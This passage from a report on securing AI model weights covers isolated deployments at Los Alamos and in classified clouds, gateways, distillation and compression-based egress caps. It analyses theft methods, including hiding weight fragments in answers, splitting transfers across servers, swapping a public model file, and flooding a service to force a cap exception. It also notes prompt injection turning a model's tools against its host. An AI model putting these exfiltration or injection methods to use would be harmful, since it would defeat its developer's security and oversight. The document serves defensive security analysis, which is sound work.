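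Accounts differ on when Venado moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on May 8, describes the move as under way. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 after moving "earlier this year". Vox says the move came in August, after researchers had used the system for many kinds of science. The laboratory is more likely to be right about its own machine, but according to both, Venado was on the classified network by the end of August.

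The August announcement called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. Models delivered by courier will tend to be somewhat out of date, although delivering each major version would keep the gap to a few months.

Scientists use the model from their desktops much as other people use ChatGPT. The laboratory said they would study subjects including the aging of plutonium and protection against biological threats. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming: "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." In 2026, a Los Alamos article marking one year of the partnership reported that use had grown.

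The move also cut off several open research projects that used Venado. Vox expected two new machines, Mission and Vision, to debut in the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and the other for less secret science. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) now puts full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Researchers who lost Venado may therefore wait two years or more for a comparable machine.

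Venado is good evidence that a commercial model can serve many researchers without any connection to its developer. Commercial models also run in classified government clouds, but the laboratory operates Venado itself. The machine has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each with a processor and an accelerator. With about 96 GB of fast memory per chip, they could hold at most 120 copies of the 2 TB model. That is plenty for a few laboratories, though very few for a public service.

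The use of o3 at Los Alamos is weak evidence that isolation protects weights. OpenAI trained o3 on ordinary servers and kept selling access to it, so a thief had no reason to attack a nuclear weapons laboratory to get a copy. The isolation at Los Alamos protects the laboratory's questions and data, but it would protect the model only if every other copy were equally secure.

### How an AI developer differs

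El Capitan has about 44,500 accelerators and draws about 30 megawatts, while the largest AI data centers need around a gigawatt. It could still handle a single frontier training run. California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and El Capitan could perform that many in about 80 days if it reached a third of its peak speed at 16-bit precision. But a developer also has to run experiments and serve customers, which takes many more machines.

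Larger sites need more repairs. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, technicians would replace about six a day at El Capitan and about 137 a day at a site with a million. For each replacement, they would bring in hardware that someone may have tampered with and take out a part that may still hold data.

Staffing would be a harder problem. The government investigates people before letting them handle weapons secrets and, with rare exceptions, clears only US citizens. At Los Alamos, foreign nationals need special approval even for the unclassified yellow network. AI developers recruit worldwide, and some of their best researchers could not get a clearance. A company can vet its own staff, but it cannot search intelligence files. Nevo proposes that government agencies develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access, and notes that this may require changes to employment law.

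Software at the laboratories probably changes more slowly than AI training code. El Capitan's operating system is based on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, which first came out in 2019, and scientists develop weapons codes over decades. AI researchers may change their training code many times a day. Livermore's one-way link suggests that moving those changes across a boundary can take minutes if the developer accepts light checks, but full testing and signing would slow the work.

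The laboratories' greatest advantage may be that the people who need the model's answers can use the classified network. A scientist asks the model on Venado a question and reads the reply on the same network. A commercial developer has to send nearly every answer to outside users, so it cannot copy the rule that nothing leaves the network without review by two people. The comparison therefore works much better for a developer's internal research than for its public products.

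Armed guards protect the laboratories, which also have legal powers that companies lack. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret as soon as anyone creates it, and passing it on intending to harm the United States can bring a life sentence. No similar law covers model weights, so companies depend mainly on contracts and trade-secret law. Such strong powers can also do harm. Lee spent nine months in jail before his plea, mostly in solitary confinement, and the judge apologized to him.

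A weapons laboratory can stop work without losing customers to a competitor. Los Alamos stopped for months in 2004 and could still expect its budget the next year. An AI company that stopped for that long might not recover, so its managers would be under great pressure to explain away a missing drive.

### Nevo's proposal for government-owned facilities

Nevo's 2025 proposal would give AI developers some of the laboratories' advantages by having the government build the facilities. Nevo argues that no existing site can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation, and that a suitable data center is unlikely without government support. The plan has three stages:

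1. The Defense and Energy Departments and CAISI, the government's AI standards center, study whether an SL5 data center is feasible. They look at existing government and commercial sites that they could convert, and work out construction requirements, legal powers and ways of running the place.
2. The Defense or Energy Department funds small pilots that run finished models but do not train them from scratch. Staff use these to test equipment, gain experience and solve design problems.
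3. The government and companies build full-scale facilities together, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government owns them, and public-private partnerships run them, as at the national laboratories. Only vetted people with a job to do there may enter.

The pilots would also do real work for government clients. Venado already does something similar, which suggests this part of the plan is practical. But Venado was not built to prevent the theft of o3's weights, so a pilot would still have to add that protection and let skilled attackers test it.

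Nevo also sees the pilots as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to be critical to national security. This would help only if nobody had already stolen the weights from the less secure servers where the developer trained them. The developer would also have to delete or lock away every other copy, and probably stop serving the model to the public. A shelter is most useful if the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

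Government money would ease the competitive problem, because no company would have to pay for SL5 alone while its rivals spent less. But at $20 billion, the full-scale facilities would cost as much as 33 El Capitans, and they would have to keep expanding as developers wanted bigger clusters.

Ownership may be more contentious than cost. A developer that trained its best models in a government building would depend on officials for access to its own product, and several rivals might have to share one site. National laboratories also answer to a single main customer, while an AI company has shareholders and many customers. Nevo would postpone the decision to adopt SL5, which the government could later require, pay for or leave to the companies. The pilots suit that approach because they cost relatively little and would be useful to government clients even if no developer moved its training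 there.

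## Serving a model from an isolated network

The scientists who use OpenAI's model on Venado share a classified network with it. Most of an AI developer's customers are on the open internet, so a developer that isolates its weights has to decide who can still use the model. The table lists four arrangements, from strictest to loosest.

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | What crosses the boundary | What a thief gains |
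| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff only | People in the developer's secured rooms | Nothing, apart from what staff carry out | No new route to the weights |
| Copy in a customer's isolated network | That customer's staff | A full copy of the weights for each new version | Another place to steal the weights from |
| Text-only gateway | Outsiders, vetted or not | Requests and answers, all day | A live path to the machines that hold the weights |
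| Weaker public model | Anyone, but only the weaker model | The weaker model's weights, or nothing if it is trained outside | The weaker model |

### Use by staff only

Thiergart and colleagues design the SL5 network for staff-only use. Employees and AI agents on the outer network query the model through an API (a software interface), and the answers stay on the isolated network. The argument for limiting use to staff is that the best models will be worth more for research than for sales, which rests partly on forecasts. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI may be only a year or two from building its next generation by itself.

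Until then, the developer has to pay for its chips without selling its best model. Staff-only use is therefore most realistic for a company that earns money from other models, or for a government-funded facility.

### Copies in classified and disconnected clouds

Several companies already supply the US government with copies of their models on isolated networks. Cloud providers run separate data centers for classified work, and officials query the models there from classified offices.

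Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the company's two classified clouds in January 2026, about five weeks after its public release. GPT-4 took much longer. It came out in March 2023, and Microsoft confirmed in May 2024 that it worked in the Top Secret cloud, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). It was approved for use there only in early 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Most of the delay probably came from building the service and getting it approved, which only had to be done once, so later models could follow quickly.

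Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) announced the service for a Secret region in November, with a government version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Lite. AWS had already put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its Top Secret cloud.

Google's air-gapped cloud is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies, according to Sambi (2026), a Google vice president. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash among the services approved for secret military data but does not give their version numbers.

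The newest models don't always reach classified clouds immediately. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (September 2026) announced GPT-5.6 for Azure Government but did not mention the more restricted Secret or Top Secret clouds. The same month, AWS (2026) added Claude Fable 5.1 to GovCloud, which is not one of its classified regions.

Microsoft calls its classified clouds air-gapped, but "isolated" is probably the safer word for such clouds. AWS offers customers of its Secret cloud dedicated high-bandwidth connections from their own networks, and now admits companies with security clearances as well as government agencies. An attacker who got malware into any connected office on a USB drive would have a network path to the cloud, though still not to the weights.

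OpenAI also has an agreement with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the models run only in the cloud, that OpenAI controls the safety software around them, and that OpenAI employees with clearances stay involved. OpenAI can also update its classifiers, the programs that flag forbidden requests. A developer can therefore keep some oversight of a copy of its model on a customer's isolated network, if the customer gives the developer's staff access.

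The agreement excludes edge devices, meaning computers in the field rather than in a data center. OpenAI says the exclusion is meant to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. It also keeps the weights out of equipment that an enemy could capture.

On May 1, 2026, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS, for networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Some of the companies were still settling details, so the announcement doesn't show that all eight had models running on these networks.

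Anthropic is not among the eight, although the Pentagon once depended on its models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted contract terms limiting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. The department rejected the terms and labeled the company a supply chain risk. A senior official said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September 10. A judge in California ruled in Anthropic's favor (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion from military contracts a month later (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

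As the dispute suggests, when a customer leaves, someone has to erase its copy of the weights from a network that the developer cannot reach. The developer must either trust the customer and the cloud provider to do it or have the right to send people to check. The developer would be wise to settle this before the first copy is installed.

### Why each copy is one more site to defend

RAND warns that securing the weights well in one place does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. It counts one, or arguably two, known leaks of a leading model, citing Meta's Llama in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither leak required breaking into the company, because both developers had given copies to outsiders. Meta had shared Llama with approved researchers, and Mistral said an employee of an early customer leaked its model.

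Suppose that an attacker has a probability p of stealing the weights from any one site in a year, and that the sites are independent. The chance of losing them from at least one of n sites is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance is about 10% with ten sites and about 40% with fifty. Real sites are not equally secure, and their risks are not independent. An attacker will choose the weakest site, and a flaw in a server design that the sites share could let an attacker into all of them.

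A copy of the weights in a classified cloud may add little risk today, because the government probably guards it better than the developer guards its own servers. But if the developer raises its own site to SL5, every customer site that holds a copy has to meet SL5 too, or the developer's expensive upgrade will do little to protect the weights.

A product from Cirrascale, a cloud company, takes Google's model further from its owner. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Dell server with eight Nvidia accelerators, which Cirrascale or the customer can own and run with no connection to Google. Cirrascale offered it as a preview in April 2026 and expected general release in June or July. The protection works roughly as follows:

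1. The weights sit only in memory that loses its contents without power, so switching the server off erases them.
2. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside protected hardware, is meant to stop even the server's owner from reading the weights.
3. If someone tampers with that protection, the server shuts down and records a marker, and it has to go back to one of the suppliers.
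4. To update the model, the customer connects the server to Google over a private line. A customer that can never connect has the whole server swapped for a new one.

All of this comes from Cirrascale's chief executive, who is selling the product. VentureBeat concludes that even someone with physical possession of the server cannot access the weights. Commercial chipmakers generally don't promise that much, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the chipmakers' security designs do not cover physical attacks. A state could buy several servers through a front company and study them in its own laboratory, with no guards to avoid. Because of the tamper marker, the state would lose a server with each failed attempt, but a $1 billion operation could easily afford that.

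Cirrascale also hopes to sell to businesses in smaller countries where Google has no data center. In some of those countries, the local government may be best placed to seize a server.

### A text-only gateway

A developer could instead keep its only copy of the model on its own, otherwise isolated network and let outsiders exchange text with it through a gateway. No leading developer appears to have announced such a gateway, but one would work roughly as follows. A public server would check the user's account, reduce the request to plain text of limited length, and pass it to a guard device on the network's boundary that accepts only text. The answer would return through the guard and over an outgoing link whose speed is capped in hardware.

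The narrow format helps because less code has to handle what an attacker sends. Programs that open PDFs or images are large and often have flaws, while a program that accepts only plain text can be small enough for people to check completely. For SL4, RAND similarly recommends shrinking the exposed part of the system until people can review all of it, and not trusting ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points.

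RAND goes further and suggests special hardware for production models, which it compares to a hardware security module, a device that uses a secret key on request but never releases it. The equivalent for AI would answer questions but have no command for reading out the weights. A key fits on one chip, but the 2 TB model needs more than ten accelerators with 192 GB of memory each, so the device would take up most of a rack and have many more parts to secure.

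Even a plain-text request can contain instructions that manipulate the model. If the model can run programs inside the enclave, an attacker could use it to run them. A model behind a gateway should therefore have no tools inside the enclave.

Users could still use the model as an agent, because it writes its commands as text and software on the customer's computer can carry them out. The gateway can support this as long as the developer lets customers' software connect to it, not only people typing.

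Experience with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, suggests this makes a big difference. One official told Vincent that the platform had no API access, could not connect to an inbox and did not let the official build agents. The official said 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and it compares different models as well as different interfaces. The War Department, however, says staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform in five months.

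Serving large numbers of people through a gateway is also difficult. If a million users each received 2,000 tokens a day, at four bytes per token, the answers would total 8 GB a day. A thief who could use all of that capacity could move the 250 GB compressed copy of the example model out in about a month. The right limit depends on the model's size, and a thief might hide weights inside answers that look normal. A few thousand vetted users are much easier to serve than the public.

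The SL5 standard's ban on external connections rules out even the small version, though RAND's exemption for production use would allow it.

### A weaker model for the public

In the loosest arrangement, the company keeps its strongest model on the isolated network and sells access to a weaker one online. The strongest model's weights stay as isolated as they would be if only staff could use that model.

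The weaker public model may have some of the stronger, isolated model's abilities. Developers often train small models on the answers of large ones, so a thief who took the public model's weights would get part of what the isolation was meant to protect. The developer could avoid this by training the public model separately, but the product would be worse.

Releasing a model trained inside also gives a thief good cover. Someone has to carry out a large file of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it which model it contains. An insider might replace a 250-billion-parameter public model, which takes up 250 GB at 8 bits per parameter, with a compressed copy of the 2-trillion-parameter one. A simple defense is to record the file's hash when training ends and have two people check it against the file at the exit. Someone should also check the file's size and structure, because the hash won't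 reveal a swap made before it was recorded.

The main difficulty with isolating the strongest model is commercial, because customers will notice if a rival sells its strongest model while the developer sells a weaker one. Isolation is easier to sustain for a limited time, for example while the developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities. Once that model goes on sale online, the most capable states have a much better chance of stealing it.

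### RAND's judgement on internet-facing models

RAND concluded in 2024 that protecting models that interact with the internet from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible" (quoted in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*). Elsewhere, RAND made the slightly narrower claim that nobody could do this with "off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles", which leaves open whether new hardware and methods could succeed.

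The judgement rests partly on how often serious flaws turn up in basic software. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, or about one every five months. Many flaws are present in deployed software for years before anyone reports them, so a capable state probably knows of several unreported ones at any time. A public service has to accept connections from strangers, so such a state could use those flaws to attack it.

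Confidential computing has made the most visible progress since 2024, when RAND called it nascent and not ready for production. By 2026, Cirrascale was relying on it to sell a leading model. It matters for public services because it could keep the weights unreadable even after an intruder took over the server. But current accelerators still need the server's main processor to provide that protection.

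Attackers have gained too, because AI models now turn known flaws into working attacks much faster. The classified clouds show that developers can serve their models away from the internet, but not that they can serve them safely on it. The SL5 standard avoids the problem by banning internet connections, and its drafters don't expect developers to reach SL5 before 2028 or 2029. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still at or below level 3 in December 2026, so RAND's judgement very probably still holds.

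### Copying through answers and misuse in place

Even if the weights never leave the isolated network, outsiders can still learn from the model's answers. In distillation, someone sends a model many requests, saves the answers and trains another model to imitate them. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets that need protection. RAND treats distillation as a separate threat, which good security elsewhere does not prevent.

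A cap on outgoing data does little to stop it. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each total about 4 GB, 1/500 the size of the 2 TB model, and every byte is output the developer meant to send. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, the answers would cost $20,000.

The developer can make distillation harder by limiting each account's usage, looking for groups of accounts that send similar requests, and withholding the model's reasoning so that an imitator has less to learn from. None of these measures works on a customer's isolated network unless the developer has people there, because the customer can collect the model's answers without anyone else seeing the requests.

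An intruder can also use the model without removing it from the network, and the size of the weights does not hinder this attack. Someone who takes over an employee's account could ask the strongest model to find flaws in another country's power grid software, then take out only the result. Over a covert channel at 1,000 bits per second, a 100-kilobyte report would take about 13 minutes to send, compared with 507 years for the full weights.

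| Harm | What the attacker gets | What else the attacker needs | Whether the developer can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of the weights | The full model, for good | Chips to run it | No |
| Distillation | An imitation, usually weaker, for good | A base model, plus chips and engineers to train it | It can cut off further answers, but not recall the imitation |
| Use in place | The full model, while access lasts | An account or a foothold, and a way to get answers out | Yes, once it notices |

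Theft of the weights is usually the worst of the three. The thief can remove the model's safeguards with a little more training, run as many copies as their chips allow, and build on the model for years. Someone who only uses the model on the developer's servers has to get past its safeguards, and the developer logs their requests and can cut off their access at any time.

The order can change if a single answer is dangerous enough. A working set of attacks on a power grid does the same damage whether the attacker stole the model or only used it for an afternoon. Distillation matters more in a long competition between developers, because a rival can repeat it with each new model without breaking into anything.

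A developer therefore has to control access to its strongest model as well as protect the weights. That means limiting the number of accounts, requiring a second person to approve sensitive requests, and monitoring activity inside the isolated network, where a long period without incidents may make people careless. RAND's report does not cover misuse of legitimate interfaces, so a developer could meet every SL5 requirement for its weights and still have done little to prevent such misuse.

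## Setting a limit on outgoing data

The SL5 standard caps how fast data may leave a weight enclave but lets the developer set the cap, which is called an egress limit. A developer could also put an egress limit on the route that carries answers to customers from an otherwise isolated network.

### Why a cap could work on servers the attacker controls

The best-known argument for such a cap is a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, which *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* builds on. Greenblatt argues that because the weights are very large compared with the text a model writes, an attacker who has taken over every server would still have to wait to extract them if the servers can send out only slightly more data than customers need. As with the SL5 standard's capped link, this works only if the servers cannot change the cap.

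How low the cap can go depends on how much text the model writes compared with the size of its weights. Greenblatt expected the two to be roughly comparable for a developer's best model. A common rule is that efficient training takes about 20 tokens per parameter, so the example model of 2 trillion parameters would train on 40 trillion tokens. If it later wrote the same number for customers, the text would take up 160 TB at four bytes per token, 80 times the size of the weights. But Greenblatt thought it plausible that compression could reduce text to 0.1 bits per token. The text would then take up 0.5 TB, a quarter of the size of the weights. A thief who used the whole allowance would need four times as long as the model is in use to get the 2 TB out.

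Both assumptions are optimistic. Greenblatt acknowledged that customers might use 10 or 100 times as many tokens as training did. At 100 times, even the compressed text would be 25 times the size of the weights. An early experiment with small open models compressed text to less than 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further work.

Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, saw about a 25% chance that the idea would provide a fairly cheap near-guarantee that nobody could take the weights without getting past the data center's physical security. Greenblatt put the chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would at least be a useful layer of defense at about 60%.

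Greenblatt later found the plan somewhat less compelling because OpenAI in particular seemed to be making smaller models. He guessed, with very low confidence, that one of them, o1-mini, had about 100 billion parameters, which would take up 100 GB at 8 bits each. These models also reason at length before answering, and users do not need to receive the reasoning, so the amount of text that has to leave shrinks too. The largest models have since grown again, so the doubt now applies mainly to the smaller models that developers sell alongside them.

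### From measured output to a cap

A developer could set a cap in six steps:

1. Measure everything that leaves the network. That includes logs, billing records, backups and monitoring data as well as answers.
2. Remove whatever the recipient does not need, such as the model's reasoning or a copy of the user's own request.
3. Compress the rest before it leaves, and unpack it outside.
4. Set the cap a little above the compressed total, then calculate how long each model inside would take to steal. If the answer is too short, serve fewer people or send them less.
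5. Enforce the cap in a simple device that the servers cannot reconfigure.
6. Decide in advance who may raise it, and for how long.

The table applies step 4 to the 2 TB model and to a copy compressed 14-fold, to 143 GB, which is about as far as published experiments support. It assumes the thief uses the entire allowance. The last two columns also assume that the defender has the same chance of noticing the theft every day, as in a simple model from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). The 5% daily chance used here is only an illustration.

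| Cap | Time to take 2 TB | Time to take 143 GB | Chance of taking 2 TB unnoticed | Chance of taking 143 GB unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 TB a day | 2 days | 3.4 hours | 90% | 99% |
| 100 GB a day | 20 days | 1.4 days | 36% | 93% |
| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 14 days | Under 0.01% | 48% |

A cap of 100 GB a day offers much less protection if the thief compresses the weights. With a cap of 10 GB a day, stealing even the compressed copy takes two weeks, but if the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each day, the thief still succeeds about half the time. The chance of noticing a state's malware may be much lower than 5% a day.

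In the comments on his post, Rinberg says the cap is meant to turn a theft that finishes before anyone can react into one that takes days or weeks. The developer then has to detect the theft through monitoring and stop it, so a cap helps little if the developer rarely checks its network.

A thief who wants to stay hidden will get much less than the full allowance. Brown and colleagues assume that the developer checks the format of all outgoing traffic, so the thief has to open accounts with the service and hide pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. The theft then takes

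T = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

days, where M is the size of the model, c the fraction left after compression, E the data each account receives per day, N the number of accounts, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. Suppose the thief runs 10,000 accounts that each receive 30 kilobytes of text a day and can use 10% of it. That gives 30 MB a day, and the 143 GB copy would take 13 years. But accounts that run software agents may receive far more text, and the 10% is a guess. Hidden data can also be hard to detect at very low rates, according to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), so it would be risky to set a high cap and rely on the checks.

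### How much text a large developer sends out

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 0.5 TB of text. Usage has grown a lot since then, and the newer public figures are outsiders' guesses. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts OpenAI's output at about 1 TB a day. The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. The post counts two bytes per token, the size of the token's ID number rather than its text, and assumes that half of the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter.

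The post gives 500 GB as the size of a trillion tokens at two bytes each, but the correct figure is 2 TB. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI's output would be about 4 TB a day.

A commenter on the post estimated outgoing data from Google's traffic, which was about 1 quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. The commenter guessed that a tenth of those tokens were output and that they came from ten data centers, which works out to about 7 TB a day in total, or 700 GB per data center. Google's traffic had recently doubled in two months, and eight more months at that rate would have multiplied it by 16. The commenter settled on 1 to 10 TB per data center per day, and Rinberg largely agreed.

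These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. They also cover all of a company's models, and outsiders don't know what share comes from the strongest one, whose weights matter most. Even so, they suggest that a cap on a mass-market service provides very little protection without compression. At 4 TB a day, the 2 TB model could leave in 12 hours and the compressed copy in 51 minutes.

### Compressing the answers

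Text compresses well because much of it is predictable. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, uses a model's predictions to encode likely tokens in fewer bits. A token with a predicted probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. A small language model can make the predictions. The developer runs one copy inside the boundary to compress each answer and an identical copy outside to restore it.

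Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), two of whose five authors work at Anthropic, tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model compressed the text to 0.18 of its original size, compared with 0.77 for gzip, a common compression program. Adding a small adapter trained on the same kind of text, such as code or fiction, improved the ratio to 0.09. In practice, software has to select the adapter based on the user's request. It selected the right one only 55% of the time, but the ratio was still 0.10 because even a wrong adapter helped.

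This method is lossless, so the user receives exactly what the strong model wrote. The main practical difficulty is that both copies of the small model must make identical predictions. Rinberg and colleagues note that current systems don't always do so, because of tiny rounding differences in the calculations. One mismatch could garble the rest of an answer. The developer also has to run the small model over every answer twice, which adds cost and delay.

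The strong model can reduce outgoing data further by rewriting its answer as briefly as possible before compression. On competition mathematics problems, this lowered the compression ratio to 0.039, or 0.034 when the model wrote ten versions and kept the one that compressed best. The user then gets either the terser answer or a version expanded by a weaker model outside. That may be fine for a worked solution, but less so for a contract or a long program where the exact wording matters.

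The most extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. A weak model outside the boundary, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes/no questions about its own solution. A strong model inside, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers, one bit each, have to leave. The questions do not need to cross the boundary because a copy of Haiku inside can generate the same ones.

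Ten bits are 0.06–0.4% of the size of a full answer, but the method often fails. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, it corrected Haiku's answer on 23–72% in the easier tests and 7–38% in the harder ones. The 72% figure comes from only 12 problems.

Even these rates probably overstate how well the method works. In the main experiment, Opus had access to the correct answer while it replied, which it could not have for a real customer. Haiku also did nearly as well on most of the easier tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from Haiku checking its work rather than from Opus's knowledge. Asking 100 questions instead of ten made little difference.

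The table shows what each method would do for a data center that sends out 1 TB a day, the low end of the commenter's range, if the cap exactly matched the compressed output.

| Method | Ratio | Cap per day | Time to take 2 TB | Time to take 143 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No compression | 1 | 1 TB | 2 days | 3.4 hours |
| Small model alone | 0.18 | 180 GB | 11 days | 19 hours |
| Small model with chosen adapter | 0.10 | 100 GB | 20 days | 1.4 days |
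| Short rewrite, best of ten | 0.034 | 34 GB | 59 days | 4 days |
| Ten yes/no answers, if they always worked | 0.004 | 4 GB | 500 days | 36 days |

The last row cannot be achieved yet. Rinberg and colleagues suggest trying the yes/no method first and falling back on a rewrite or lossless compression when it fails, but the fallbacks would use nearly all of the allowance. If half of the answers fit into ten bits and the other half needed lossless compression at 0.10, the average would be about 0.05, so the cap could fall only by half, to 50 GB a day. Rinberg's post says the method is not ready for production.

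A developer could probably deploy lossless compression soon, shrinking its outgoing data about tenfold. That would roughly offset a thief's 14-fold compression of the weights. A thief might do better by using the developer's chips to train a smaller imitation of the model and stealing that, though Greenblatt thought it would be hard to use so many chips unnoticed.

### Spikes, extra sites and video

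Traffic varies through the day, so a cap set at the average would leave customers waiting at busy times. Suppose a service sends out 100 GB a day on average but three times that rate at its peak. A fixed cap high enough for the peak would allow 300 GB a day. A thief could use the spare 200 GB a day to take the compressed copy in 17 hours without slowing any customer down.

Token bucket rate limiting, recommended in a reply to Rinberg's post, handles this better. The allowance builds up steadily, and the service can save unused allowance for busy periods, up to a fixed reserve. With an allowance of 100 GB a day and a reserve of 20 GB, a thief could take at most 120 GB on the first day and 100 GB on each later day. The reserve helps with a busy hour but is too small for a busy week. If a product launch doubles demand for a month, the developer has to raise the cap or turn customers away.

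The cap also has to apply to the total across all machines, not to each one separately. Rinberg gives the example of an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the 2 TB model, that is 200 MB per server, which a fast connection can send in a couple of seconds.

The same problem arises with several data centers. If ten sites each hold the weights and each may send out 100 GB a day, an attacker inside all ten could take a different tenth of the model from each and have all of it in two days. Dividing one allowance among the sites is safer, and an attacker inside only one site would need ten times as long as if that site had the full allowance. But the developer needs some spare allowance at every site in case another site fails and its customers have to move. Some sites may also belong to cloud companies, whose equipment the developer cannot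 fully control.

Images, speech and video are a bigger problem, because they are much larger than text and ordinary services already send them compressed. Brown and colleagues describe an average user who receives ten pages of text a day, and richer versions of the service that add one image, half an hour of speech, and eventually live video. The table gives estimates of the data a million such users would receive, assuming 30 kilobytes for the text, 500 kilobytes per image, speech at 24,000 bits per second, and half an hour of video at 1 million bits per second.

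| What each user receives | Total for a million users | Time to take 2 TB | Time to take 143 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 30 GB a day | 67 days | 5 days |
| Text and an image | 530 GB a day | 4 days | 6.5 hours |
| Text, an image and speech | 5.9 TB a day | 8 hours | 35 minutes |
| Text, an image, speech and video | 231 TB a day | 12 minutes | Under a minute |

A developer can reduce outgoing data by producing media outside the boundary. For example, the protected model can send out a script, which a separate, less valuable model converts to speech. Half an hour of speech is about 4,500 words, or 27 kilobytes of text, which is 1/200 the size of the recording. This doesn't work for a model that generates sound or pictures directly, so a developer that wants a low cap may have to keep such a model off the protected network or limit it to internal use.

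### Enforcing the cap and deciding who may raise it

A cap is attractive partly because it is simple to check. Rinberg argues that the code should take fewer than 200 lines, or that the capacity of a wire could itself set the limit. An old 10-megabit Ethernet link, for example, can carry at most 108 GB a day in each direction, so equipment that supports nothing faster would enforce the 100 GB cap almost exactly, and malware on the servers could not speed it up. With a slow wire, however, a developer cannot save unused allowance for busy periods. That requires a small programmable device, whose software the developer has to protect.

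The device should count every byte, including the addresses and control information attached to each packet, since malware could hide data there too. This is a problem for chatbots that show an answer word by word. After good compression a token is less than 2 bits, but a typical internet packet needs at least 320 bits of addressing, so sending each token in its own packet would use nearly the whole allowance on addressing. Greenblatt proposed instead sending perhaps ten tokens from each of 128 conversations in a single message.

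*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends requiring every message that leaves an inference server to match a request that came in. Malware then could not start a transfer by itself. Someone outside would have to keep sending requests, and the developer could trace those to an account.

The people who run the servers should not be able to raise the cap, and neither should the model. A sensible rule would require two people from the security team to change the device in person, and would restore the old limit automatically after a set time. Even a short exception is dangerous. If staff raised a cap of 100 GB a day to 1 TB for a single afternoon, the compressed copy could leave the network before they lowered it again. An attacker could provoke the exception by flooding the service with requests until customers complained. When traffic spikes suddenly,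 it is safer to let the service slow down while someone finds the source.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic is the only leading developer known to have described such a cap on its own systems. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), published with the release of Claude Opus 4, lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new security measures and describes them as more experimental than the rest. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual.

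The company expected that "over time" it would become very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its network. It did not claim that the limits were already low enough, and it still had to reduce exceptions and bypasses across its security controls. The early benefit was more modest: to limit outgoing data, staff first had to find out what was leaving and why, which helped them detect and respond to attacks.

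In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the controls make large-scale theft of weights "more time-consuming and detectable", which is a weaker claim than prevention. Its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview used the same words two months later. Both reports exclude state attacks that use new chains of unknown flaws, because defending against them would take more investment in security than the company had made.

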